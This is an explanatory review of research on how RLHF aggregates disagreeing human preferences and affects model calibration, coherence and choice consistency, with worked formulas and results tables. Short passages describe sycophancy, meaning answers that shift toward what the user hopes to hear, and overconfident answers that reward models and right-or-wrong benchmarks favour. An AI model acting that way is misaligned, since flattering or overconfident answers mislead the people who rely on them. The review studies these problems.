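Ana and Bob prefer red to blue, Ana and Carla prefer blue to green, and Bob and Carla prefer green to red. Each rater is consistent, but the majority prefers red to blue, blue to green, and green to red, which voting theorists call a Condorcet cycle. Each colour wins half of its comparisons, so the formula gives all three the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair, although the raters actually split two to one each time.

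If the colours earned equal rewards, the ideal policy would keep the starting model's odds between them. In practice, Maura-Rivero and colleagues expect chance variation in training to give one colour a slightly higher reward. Strong optimisation could then make the model choose that colour most of the time, although the raters gave no reason to favour it.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved what the formula does with disagreement in general. It ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda introduced in the 18th century. An answer's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it when it competes with each of the other answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Suppose that there are unlimited comparisons, every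 pair is equally common, and each answer can have any score. Setting the derivative of the reward model's loss to zero gives, for every answer y,

$$\sum_{z\ne y}P(y\succ z)=\sum_{z\ne y}\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)$$

where P(y ≻ z) is the share of people who prefer y to z. The left side is y's Borda count before averaging. Across answers, a higher reward always goes with a larger total on the right, so the rewards put the answers in the same order as their Borda counts.

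Borda counting can rank an option first even when a majority prefers another. Suppose that two people rank red first, green second and blue last, while three people rank blue first, red second and green last. A colour gets one point each time a person ranks another colour below it, so red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, and red receives the highest reward. The fitted scores predict that 58% of people prefer red to blue, but only 40% do.

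Without green, blue would have won by three votes to two. Adding green reverses the order of red and blue, even though nobody's opinion of those two depends on it. This breaks the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule that adding an option should not change the preference between the original two. Halpern and colleagues explain that near-copies of an answer can have a similar effect. A language model often words one answer in many ways, so rewards can depend on how many versions happened to be in the comparisons. Giving less weight to answers with many near-copies would reduce the problem.

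The failures depend on how developers collect and use the data. If they replaced the individual votes on each pair with the majority's choice, blue would win in the example. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects majorities when a single evaluator labels each comparison, as was usual for InstructGPT. Real reward models also can't score each answer independently, which creates a further problem. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) note in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that Borda counting always respects a unanimous preference. Halpern and colleagues describe their proof that a reward model restricted to a weighted sum of fixed features may fail to do so.

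These results concern how fairly RLHF combines people's preferences, and they are weak evidence that the trained model will be inconsistent. Once the reward model is trained, its scores for two answers to a prompt are fixed, so adding a third possible answer does not change which of the two ranks higher. Listing an extra option in the prompt can change the ranking, because the reward model is then scoring answers to a new prompt.

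### Distortion of average welfare

A reward model describes a user whose utility best explains everyone's comparisons. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls this user "mythical", and serving that user consistently may leave real people badly off. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for university applicants, most of them from richer families. Most users would rather not read about a grant for poorer students, so RLHF teaches the model to mention it less. The majority gains slightly, but the students who need the grant lose a great deal.

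Gölz and colleagues define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the trained policy provides, in the worst case. If the best policy would average 0.8 and the trained one averages 0.4, the ratio is 2. They give each user utilities between 0 and 1, and assume that each user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with the gap in utility multiplied by a number η in place of the gap in reward. A larger η means that choices follow utilities more reliably. With one comparison per user, every method has a distortion of at least

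$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

in some cases. At η = 5, this is about 2.5, so even the best method may achieve only 40% of the possible average.

For large η, RLHF's worst case is at least about η, twice the unavoidable level, and it can grow exponentially when the policy must stay close to the starting model. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the unavoidable level. It compares whole policies and looks for one whose answers no rival policy can beat on average. For Ana, Bob and Carla, it would choose each colour a third of the time.

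In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues traced the exponential growth to a mismatch between the answers people compared and those the starting model tends to give. Without the mismatch, RLHF that also limits extreme rewards comes within a constant factor of the best possible result. Developers could therefore avoid much of the loss by collecting comparisons of the starting model's own answers.

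Results can be good on average but poor for some groups. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extended the best possible guarantee to every group in a list chosen in advance. In experiments with people's coffee ratings and synthetic ratings, their method lowered distortion for every group they evaluated.

### Reasons to expect more consistency

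A base model imitates many authors who disagree, so its answers to related questions may reflect different people's views. Post-training teaches it to answer as a single character, the assistant. If that character has stable beliefs and preferences, its answers should contradict one another less often.

But having a character does not guarantee consistency. Andrews cites a 2025 experiment by Wen in which giving models roles such as "economist" in the prompt substantially reduced their compliance with GARP. This is only indirect evidence about RLHF, because the assistant's character comes from training rather than a prompt.

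RLHF also tends to concentrate probability on fewer answers, which removes some random contradictions. Suppose that a model tends to rank A above B and B above C, and follows this order with probability p in each of the three possible comparisons. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that its choices form a cycle is

$$p^2(1-p)+p(1-p)^2=p(1-p)$$

The choices form a cycle 24% of the time at p = 0.6 and less than 5% of the time at p = 0.95.

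Training that pushes a model's choice probabilities closer to 0 or 1 makes its choices more consistent only if its underlying tendencies are consistent. If a model leans towards A over B, B over C and C over A, and follows each leaning independently with probability p, the chance of a cycle is p³ + (1 − p)³. Raising p from 0.6 to 0.95 increases that chance from 28% to 86%. The same training could therefore make a model's choices more consistent on one subject and less consistent on another.

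### Reasons to expect less

Human raters don't follow expected utility theory. Suppose most of them approve of advice to take a certain $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000, and also of advice to take a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000. A reward model trained on their ratings will learn to score both pieces of advice highly. Its ranking of answers is transitive within each prompt, but no utility function for money is consistent with both choices.

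Raters also apply different standards at different times. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or whether the instructions put helpfulness or harmlessness first. When developers combine such ratings, the reward model has to fit conflicting ratings without the information that would explain the conflicts.

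Training on approval may also make answers depend on what the user wants to hear. Pres and colleagues treat sycophancy as a failure to give the same answer when only the user's stated opinion has changed. Suppose a model gives rain a 70% chance when the user hopes for rain and 40% when the user hopes for sun. Someone could sell it a bet that pays $1 if it rains, charging $0.70 in the first conversation, and buy the same bet back for $0.40 in the second.

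A model should adapt its advice to the user to some extent. A person who can't afford to lose should get different advice about the $4,000 gamble from someone who can. Andrews therefore recommends giving the model a fixed role within each set of questions and testing its consistency in that role.

### Penalising inconsistency directly

Developers could also add the missing term to the training objective. Pres and colleagues propose

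$$\max_\theta\ \Big[J(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x_1,\dots,x_n,y_1,\dots,y_n)\big]\Big]$$

where J is the ordinary objective, φ scores how well answers to related prompts fit together, and λ sets how much that counts. For the two questions about rain, φ could fall as the sum of the answers moves away from 100%.

Andrews uses the theorems of decision theory to choose φ. The procedure has three steps:

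1. Software generates related events, budgets or investments.
2. The model states probabilities or makes choices.
3. A program calculates a penalty, such as L for probabilities or 1 minus the efficiency index for purchases.

The program already has the logical relations and prices, so nobody has to label the answers or wait to learn whether it rained. The penalty would be 0.10 for the weather example and 0.20 for the purchases of apples and loaves. Software can also describe the same problem in several ways, so that the penalty covers contradictions caused by wording.

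RLHF rewards answers that people prefer, whereas these penalties discourage answers that are inconsistent with each other, whatever the underlying values. Andrews intends them to supplement human feedback, since a model trained on them alone could adopt any coherent set of beliefs and goals. Andrews proves results about the penalties but reports no experiment that trains a model on them.

Africa and Mani found that a related method, training a model to agree with itself, can strengthen a fault the model already has. A penalty for incoherent probabilities carries a similar risk. A model that gives a 60% chance of rain and a 60% chance of no rain could avoid the penalty by lowering the more accurate estimate to 40%.

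## Does RLHF distort the probabilities a model states?

In 2023, OpenAI used part of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, to test GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training. Calibration is how closely the probabilities a model gives to answers match how often those answers are right. The average gap between the two was 0.7 percentage points in the base model and 7.4 points after post-training, about ten times as large.

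The probabilities here are the ones GPT-4 assigned to the letters A, B, C and D as its next token. They aren't numbers that it wrote in a reply. To get the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort N answers into M bins by probability. They then average the gap between each bin's share of correct answers, acc, and its mean probability, conf, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it, n:

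$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_m-\text{conf}_m\big|$$

An overconfident model might produce these invented results:

| Mean probability | Answers | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 20 | 50% | 5 points |
| 75% | 30 | 60% | 15 points |
| 95% | 50 | 80% | 15 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.13. A low ECE does not show that a model knows the answers, because a model that gave all four options 25% on every question would have an ECE of zero.

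OpenAI's comparison covers GPT-4's whole post-training, including the example answers and the rule-based rewards, so RLHF may not have caused all of the distortion.

### Why preferred answers get too much probability

Pre-training favours calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a base model gave too much probability overall to the texts it treats as likely, scaling those probabilities down would reduce its loss. Training should make such a simple improvement.

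Reinforcement learning has a different optimum from pre-training. Suppose that, given the information a model has, answer A is right 60% of the time and B 40%, and let q be the probability that the model answers A. The pre-training loss is lowest at q = 0.6. If each right answer earns a reward of 1, the expected reward is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), or 0.4 + 0.2q, which is highest at q = 1. The KL penalty keeps the optimal q below 1, but if the reward model scores A higher than B by 1 and β is 0.5, q still rises from 0.6 to 0.92. A was already the model's top choice, so the model's exam score doesn't change. This is consistent with GPT-4's exam results, which were about the same before and after RLHF.

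Open models give some evidence about which training stage harms calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that the base Mistral 7B model and a version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through DPO. Unlike DPO, supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as pre-training. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), supervised fine-tuning restored the calibration of a small Qwen model whose original training had ended with reinforcement learning. More reinforcement learning on the same data also narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, but only because the model got more answers right.

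An average can hide the most damaging errors. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 22,267 factual questions before and after post-training, and counted the wrong answers to which a model gave a probability of at least 95%. The base models made between 38 and 104 of these errors, and the post-trained models made between 560 and 2,061. Accuracy also fell by 8 to 11 percentage points after post-training, but that explains little of the rise. In Mistral 7B, wrong answers increased by 22% overall, while confident ones increased fourteenfold. Asking again often fails to expose these errors, since 68% of them came back unchanged in repeated samples.

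### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

If training sharpens all of a model's probabilities in the same way, a single adjustment can largely reverse it. Developers raise each probability to the power 1/T, where T is called the temperature, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

$$p_i'=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that a model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless looked very badly calibrated, but that a single temperature adjustment largely fixed this on several tests. They used a temperature of 2.5, which turns probabilities of 92% and 8% into 73% and 27%. The training had therefore exaggerated the model's confidence without destroying the information in it. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that no temperature adjustment could repair.

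Adjusting the temperature helped GPT-4 less. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, had no access to GPT-4's token probabilities, so they asked each question ten times and counted how often the most common answer came up. Ten samples give only a rough estimate of the model's confidence. The best temperature reduced the calibration error from 0.219 to 0.165 on science questions and from 0.445 to 0.334 on TruthfulQA.

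### Confidence stated in words

ChatGPT users don't see token probabilities, but they can ask the model how sure it is. Tian and colleagues found that the model's stated probability was often a better guide to whether its answer was correct than the token probabilities were. The stated probability was even more reliable when the model had to give four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers used the most likely one.

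| Model | Source of the confidence | Trivia | Science | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Ten samples | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| GPT-3.5 | Stated, one guess | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| GPT-3.5 | Stated, four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | Ten samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| GPT-4 | Stated, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| GPT-4 | Stated, four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

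(Tian and colleagues describe their error as based on squared gaps, so these figures shouldn't be set beside OpenAI's 0.074.)

The table compares ways of questioning a model that has already been through RLHF, so it doesn't show whether the base model would have stated its confidence better or worse. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) made that comparison for six open models in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, and stated percentages got worse in every one. In Llama 3.1 70B, the ECE rose from 0.17 to 0.41. Their test was harsher than Tian's because they asked for the model's confidence in all four options, not just its best guess.

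They also found that a model's confidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. Stated percentages were 18 points higher on average when the same answer appeared in the assistant's turn instead of the user's. This is a failure of consistency as well as calibration, because the question and answer are identical in both cases.

### Reward models that prefer confident answers

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, traced stated overconfidence to the reward model. They added a high confidence score to one copy of an answer and a low score to another, then ran reward models on both. The models consistently gave the confident copy a higher reward, even when the answer was bad. A policy trained on such a reward model can therefore increase its reward by stating high confidence.

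The wording of an answer also affects its reward. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model from the OpenAssistant project gave plain answers an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Human feedback doesn't have to penalise hedging. OpenAI told InstructGPT's labellers to reward humility, and the model hedged even when asked what happens if a cannonball is fired at a pumpkin.

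How much this bias harms calibration is less clear than Leng and colleagues suggest. They report that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but in their own results for Llama 3 8B answering directly, the ECE fell on four of six datasets. Accuracy rose on all four, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy for a model that is always very confident. Their two remedies did better than ordinary PPO, which had an ECE of 0.173 on a test of common sense. One trains the reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones, and it reduced the ECE to 0.121. The other leaves the reward model unchanged but adjusts its scores during PPO, and it reduced the ECE to 0.046.

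### Newer GPT models

Overconfidence persisted in models after GPT-4. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o gave a confidence of exactly 100% on 22.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o mini did so on 45.7%.

*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) covers two smaller GPT-5 models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, on datasets that involve judging texts for qualities such as politeness. The ECE of stated confidence was 0.33 for GPT-5-mini and 0.27 for GPT-5-nano on one dataset, and 0.62 and 0.45 on another. A correction fitted to 1,000 labelled examples brought all four values below 0.03. However, the corrected confidence matched accuracy only on average and did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome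 (1 if right, 0 if wrong), fell only to 0.235 for GPT-5-mini on the first dataset, while stating 50% every time would score 0.25.

These are hard tasks with disputable labels, so the figures don't show that GPT-5 is worse calibrated than GPT-4. Newer models can be better calibrated than older ones. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), when GPT-4 gave its answer to a medical exam question a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time at the same probability.

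### Scores that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, blame much of the remaining overconfidence on the way developers score models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examines ten popular benchmarks, nine of which mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining.

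OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, illustrates the point with SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-thinking-mini, but it was also wrong nearly three times as often. If a point were deducted for each mistake, o4-mini would score −51 and GPT-5-thinking-mini −4. The test measures willingness to guess. It doesn't measure calibration, because neither model had to give a probability.

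The proposed remedy is to announce a confidence threshold t with each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. A model whose answer is right with probability p can then expect

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75% the penalty is 3 points, so an answer with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.6 points on average and the model does better to abstain.

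This argument about incentives doesn't depend on human raters. A program that rewards only right answers creates the same pressure, so replacing human comparisons with checkable tasks won't remove it unless the reward also gives credit for admitting doubt.

### Probabilities that contradict one another

Calibration compares a model's probabilities with what happens. Coherence, which is the part of decision-theoretic consistency that concerns probabilities, compares them with each other.

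Sharpening could damage both. Suppose that exactly one of three teams will win a cup, with chances of 50%, 25% and 25%, and that a user asks about each team in a separate conversation. If training has squared the model's odds, the favourite stays at 50%, because squaring odds of 1:1 leaves them unchanged. The odds for each of the other teams go from 1:3 to 1:9, which lowers their probabilities from 25% to 10%. The three probabilities now add up to 70%, and a bettor could make a Dutch book against the model. This example is hypothetical, and a real model's errors may not follow such a simple rule.

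Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested coherence by asking for related probabilities separately and combining them into sums that should equal zero, such as

$$P(A)+P(B)-P(A\text{ and }B)-P(A\text{ or }B)$$

Someone who answered 50% to everything would pass this test but fail on P(A) − P(A and B) − P(A and not B), which should be 0 but would come to −0.5. Detecting incoherence therefore takes several such sums. Andrews reports that Zhu and Griffiths found systematic violations in several families of models.

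More recent models vary in how coherent their stated probabilities are. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests seven frontier models on the law of total probability. For example, if a strike has a 30% chance of happening, and a train is late 80% of the time during a strike and 20% otherwise, the overall chance of a late train must be 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 38%. The researchers reworded each question to separate unstable answers from lasting contradictions. Two models were coherent to within about 2 percentage points on average, while three had persistent errors that differed from question to question. Longer reasoning was not associated with greater coherence. In every model, large contradictions were associated with inaccurate answers.

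Paleka and colleagues (2025), whose work Andrews summarises, found the same link with accuracy in forecasts of real events. They measured incoherence as arbitrage, the improvement in score that someone could guarantee by adjusting the forecasts without knowing the outcome. If a model gives 60% to rain and 60% to no rain, its squared errors add up to 0.52 whether or not it rains. Changing both forecasts to 50% reduces the total to 0.50 in either case. Forecasts from models that reasoned at length still allowed substantial arbitrage.

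Those tests cover only finished models, so they can't show whether post-training made the models more or less coherent. For GPT models, the only direct before-and-after evidence on probabilities is OpenAI's GPT-4 comparison, which found that calibration worsened. Results from the open models make it likely that training on preferences caused part of that loss, but reinforcement learning need not have this effect. When Chandak and colleagues used it to reward correct forecasts, arbitrage on Paleka's benchmark fell. The effect probably depends more on what the reward measures than on the algorithm.

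## How consistent are the choices GPT models make?

When their options are few and clear, GPT models rarely make circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. But changing the wording, reordering the options or adding one that nobody would want can change what they choose or how firmly they choose it. Most of the evidence comes from models that had already been through all of OpenAI's post-training, so it can't isolate the effect of RLHF.

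### Budget choices in GPT-3.5

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, ran one of the earliest tests of consistency. They asked GPT-3.5 to divide 100 points between two goods at each of 25 sets of prices. They repeated this set of 25 choices 100 times in each of four domains, and gave the same kinds of task to 347 people in the United States.

They scored each set of 25 choices on the critical cost efficiency index, which is 1 when the choices satisfy GARP. The table gives the averages. The last two columns come from variations on the task.

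| The two goods | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices restated | GPT-3.5, list of 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money today and money in a month | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for oneself and for a stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

In the main test, GPT-3.5 scored 0.997 or higher in every domain, always above the human average. Between 81 and 95 of the 100 sets in each domain contained no violation. Making the model's answers more random hardly changed the scores.

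The wording mattered much more. In the main test, the prompt stated how many units of a good one point would buy. When Chen and colleagues instead stated how many points one unit would cost, the budgets stayed the same but every score fell. GPT-3.5 had almost always bought less of a good as its price rose. Under the new wording, this response nearly vanished in two domains and reversed in a third. Scores also fell when the model had to pick from a list of 11 ways to divide the points. These changes also made people less consistent, but the drop was larger for GPT-3.5.

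Even the high scores are weaker evidence than they look, because a test with two goods is lenient. If a buyer prefers bundle A to B, B to C and C to A in such a test, at least two of the purchases must directly contradict each other, so the test never checks transitivity separately. A cycle without a direct contradiction is possible only with three or more goods. The test can still detect random choice, since 99.9% of simulated buyers who chose at random failed it.

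A model can also earn a perfect score by following a simple arithmetic rule. If one point buys three units of meat or one unit of tomatoes, the model divides its points in the same ratio, 75 to 25. A buyer who follows this rule at all prices satisfies GARP, because the rule maximises the sum of the square roots of the two quantities. The utility function that Chen and colleagues fitted to GPT-3.5's choices was close to this sum in all four domains. The model gave almost equal weight to meat and tomatoes, to money now and money later, and to its own payment and a stranger's. People gave their own payment about three times the weight of a stranger's.

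The similar results across unrelated domains suggest that GPT-3.5 was applying a rule to the numbers in the prompt. Such a rule would probably fail when the prompt states the numbers the other way round. Chen and colleagues offer a related explanation, that the model falls back on patterns common in its training text when a task is unfamiliar. These patterns might be an equal split under the new price wording and an all-or-nothing choice when the prompt gives a list.

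### Forced choices between 500 outcomes

Later work covered a much wider range of preferences. For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world each model would prefer, requiring it to answer "A" or "B".

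They repeated each question and swapped the order of the options, then recorded how often the model chose each outcome. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so a program selected the most informative ones. The researchers then fitted a utility model in which each outcome x has an average utility μ and a variance σ², to allow for choices that vary from one trial to the next:

$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

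Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x's average utility is 1 point higher than y's and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. Any set of average utilities puts the outcomes in a transitive order, so the researchers tested how well the fitted utilities predicted choices left out of the fitting. The predictions were more accurate for larger models.

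Mazeika and colleagues also looked directly for preference cycles in randomly drawn sets of three outcomes. Random answers would produce a cycle 25% of the time, but the rate in the largest models was below 1%.

Combining the answers from both orders of the options hides one kind of inconsistency. A model that always answered "A" would choose each outcome half the time, so it would count as indifferent between them in the utility model. But a user who asked the question only once would get an answer that depended on the order.

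The expected-utility test extends the method to lotteries. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a utility to each lottery and compared it with the average utility of the lottery's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The gap shrank as models became more capable, both when the prompt gave the probabilities and when the model had to supply its own. For example, the utility of a Democratic victory in the 2028 US presidential election should be an average over the possible candidates. But particular reversals can still occur when the average gap is small, like the one between a certain $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000.

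One of their results for GPT-4o suggests that its choices may be inconsistent over time. They offered it $1,000 now or a different sum after a delay, and its choices closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, on which the present value of a sum A paid after t months is A/(1 + kt). With k at 0.25, $1,200 in a month is worth only $960, less than $1,000 now. If both payments are a year further away, the $1,000 is worth $250 and the $1,200 is worth $282. A model with these preferences would choose the $1,200 a year ahead, but switch to the $1,000 once it was available immediately. The researchers did not observe such a reversal directly, because every offer compared money now with money later.

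The fitted utilities also implied that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, a preference OpenAI probably did not intend.

### Making one option better in seven steps

A utility function that fits a fixed list of choices may not fit new ones. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested this by changing the outcomes. If a model prefers outcome A to outcome B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. A model that prefers improved A to A, A to B, and B to improved A has a preference cycle.

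They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and picked one feature of each that makes it better or worse. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote three weaker and three stronger versions, forming a seven-step ladder with the original in the middle. A hypothetical ladder about a polluted river might run from slightly cleaner water to water that is safe to drink. People reviewed the ladders, and GPT-5.5 checked whether each step was a clear improvement. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed.

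Each model then compared every step of every ladder with 30 fixed outcomes, 20 times per pair. The seven win rates for one ladder against one fixed outcome form a curve, so each model produced 3,000 curves. A curve passes the strictest test if the win rate never falls from one step to the next.

The table includes two looser measures. The middle column gives the average fit between each curve and the nearest curve that moves in a single direction, where 1 is a perfect fit. The last column gives the share of curves with a statistically reliable trend from the worst step to the best.

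| Model | Curves that never fall | Fit | Curves with a reliable trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 0.880 | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 58.6% | 0.914 | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 0.932 | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini with reasoning | 74.3% | 0.962 | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 0.853 | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano with reasoning | 58.2% | 0.928 | 76.8% |
| GLM-4.5 base model | 10.1% | 0.964 | 87.4% |
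| GLM-4.5 after post-training | 79.5% | 0.957 | 79.1% |
| GLM-4.5 after post-training, with reasoning | 70.7% | 0.955 | 75.8% |

When GPT-5.4 compared two steps of the same ladder directly, it chose the better one 99% of the time, so its failures don't come from misunderstanding the ladders. Yet the better step sometimes did worse than the other when each was compared with a third outcome.

On the strict measure, reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models, but it lowered the score of GLM-4.5, an open model, by nearly 9 percentage points. Larger GPT-5.4 models did not consistently score higher. Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning, and Nano with reasoning did better than the full model without it. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training a small model to imitate a larger one may make the small model's values more coherent, but they did not test this.

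The results also varied by subject. For GPT-5.4 with reasoning, 90% of curves about life and species passed, compared with 10% of those about religion. Ajayi and colleagues link such differences to genuine disagreement in the training text, but the benchmark has only four ladders on life and species and one on religion, so a few unusual statements could produce differences that large.

### What the strict measure rewards

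The strict measure can give a high score to a model that barely responds to the ladder, and a low score to one that responds sensibly. Three invented curves illustrate the problem:

| Model | Win rate at steps 1 to 7 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 0.41, 0.45, 0.52, 0.51, 0.58, 0.63, 0.70 | Fails |
| Decisive | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Passes |
| Unresponsive | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Passes |

The gradual model fails because of a fall of 0.01 at the fourth step. The decisive model has the same preferences but always picks the option it prefers, so the fall disappears. A model's score can therefore rise just because the model becomes more decisive, with no change in its preferences. The unresponsive model passes even though its choices don't respond to the improvement in the outcome.

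A flat curve can be reasonable. If the fixed outcome is the end of world hunger, no improvement to a river should beat it. But flat curves make the strict score hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest strict score, 80.1%, but also the lowest share of curves with a reliable trend, 58.0%. On average, its win rates barely changed from the bottom of a ladder to the top.

The GPT-5.4 models show a similar pattern. Reasoning raised the strict score of all three but lowered the share of curves with a reliable trend by 9 to 12 percentage points. An increase in flat curves would have both effects. The fit also improved in all three, so part of the gain probably reflects fewer ups and downs, but the strict score alone would overstate the improvement.

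The measure is least reliable for comparing GLM-4.5's base model with its post-trained version. Ajayi and colleagues read the base model's preferences from its exact token probabilities, so even a tiny dip counted as a failure. They sampled 20 choices from the post-trained version at a setting that nearly always selects the likelier answer, which tended to hide small dips. On the two looser measures, the base model did slightly better. The rise from 10.1% to 79.5% is therefore poor evidence that post-training made GLM-4.5's values more coherent.

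A fall in a curve can produce a preference cycle only if it crosses 50%. If a model chooses an outcome over the alternative 90% of the time and the improved version 80% of the time, it still prefers both to the alternative. The strict measure counts falls whether or not they cross 50%. This distinction helps to reconcile the results with those of Mazeika and colleagues. A model can have very few cycles among 500 unrelated outcomes and still be unreliable about the small differences between neighbouring steps.

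### Option order and inferior options

Investment choices offer a cleaner test because researchers can describe each option with two numbers. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models without reasoning, including GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, to choose between portfolios. Each portfolio had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how widely the return may vary.

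Both GPT models had a perfect score for transitivity and always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both counts. Most other models came close, although Claude 4.5 Haiku ranked only 85.7% of the relevant sets of three portfolios transitively.

The same models did badly on two tests of whether irrelevant changes affect their choices. In one, options A and B were the same portfolio, so a model with no bias towards a position or letter should choose each half the time. Scores ran from 0, for always choosing the same option, to 1, for an even split. GPT-4o scored 0.009 and GPT-4o mini 0.008. This bias does no harm when the portfolios are identical, but it can decide the choice between two portfolios of nearly equal value.

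The perfect transitivity scores come from choices that Buchanan and Foster had corrected for position. They presented each pair in both orders and removed the part of the preference that came from the order. When someone asks GPT-4o for advice only once, the answer isn't corrected in this way.

In the other test, they added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the originals. Under the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the odds of choosing one original over the other should stay the same. They scored this with

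$$I=\frac{2}{1+e^{|D|}}$$

where D is the change in the logarithm of those odds. A score of 1 means no change. GPT-4o scored 0.301, which corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 5.6. If GPT-4o had been evenly split between the originals, a change of that size would make it choose one of them 85% of the time. GPT-4o mini scored 0.586, a factor of about 2.4.

The inferior option thus mostly affects how strongly a model prefers one portfolio to another. It changes the final choice only when that preference was weak. A seller who knew which way each inferior option would shift the model's preference could still exploit this by adding such options to a list until a close decision went in the seller's favor.

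Consistent models can also disagree with one another. Buchanan and Foster fitted each model's choices with the utility function

$$V=\mu-\beta(\sigma^2+\mu^2)$$

where μ is the expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation and β measures dislike of risk. They estimated β at 0.007 for GPT-4o and 0.004 for GPT-4o mini. Take a portfolio with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 10% and 30%. The formula gives them values of about 4.1 and 3.0 for GPT-4o, which should choose the safer one. For GPT-4o mini the values are 4.5 and 6.0, so it should choose the riskier one. Neither model is being inconsistent, but a customer who switched to the cheaper model could get the opposite advice without knowing why.

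### Does more thinking help?

The ladder results suggest that reasoning makes GPT-5.4 more consistent, at least in part. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Sparks of Rationality*. They wrote tests of the completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence axioms, and gave them to several families of language models with and without reasoning before answering. The models satisfied the axioms more often when they reasoned first.

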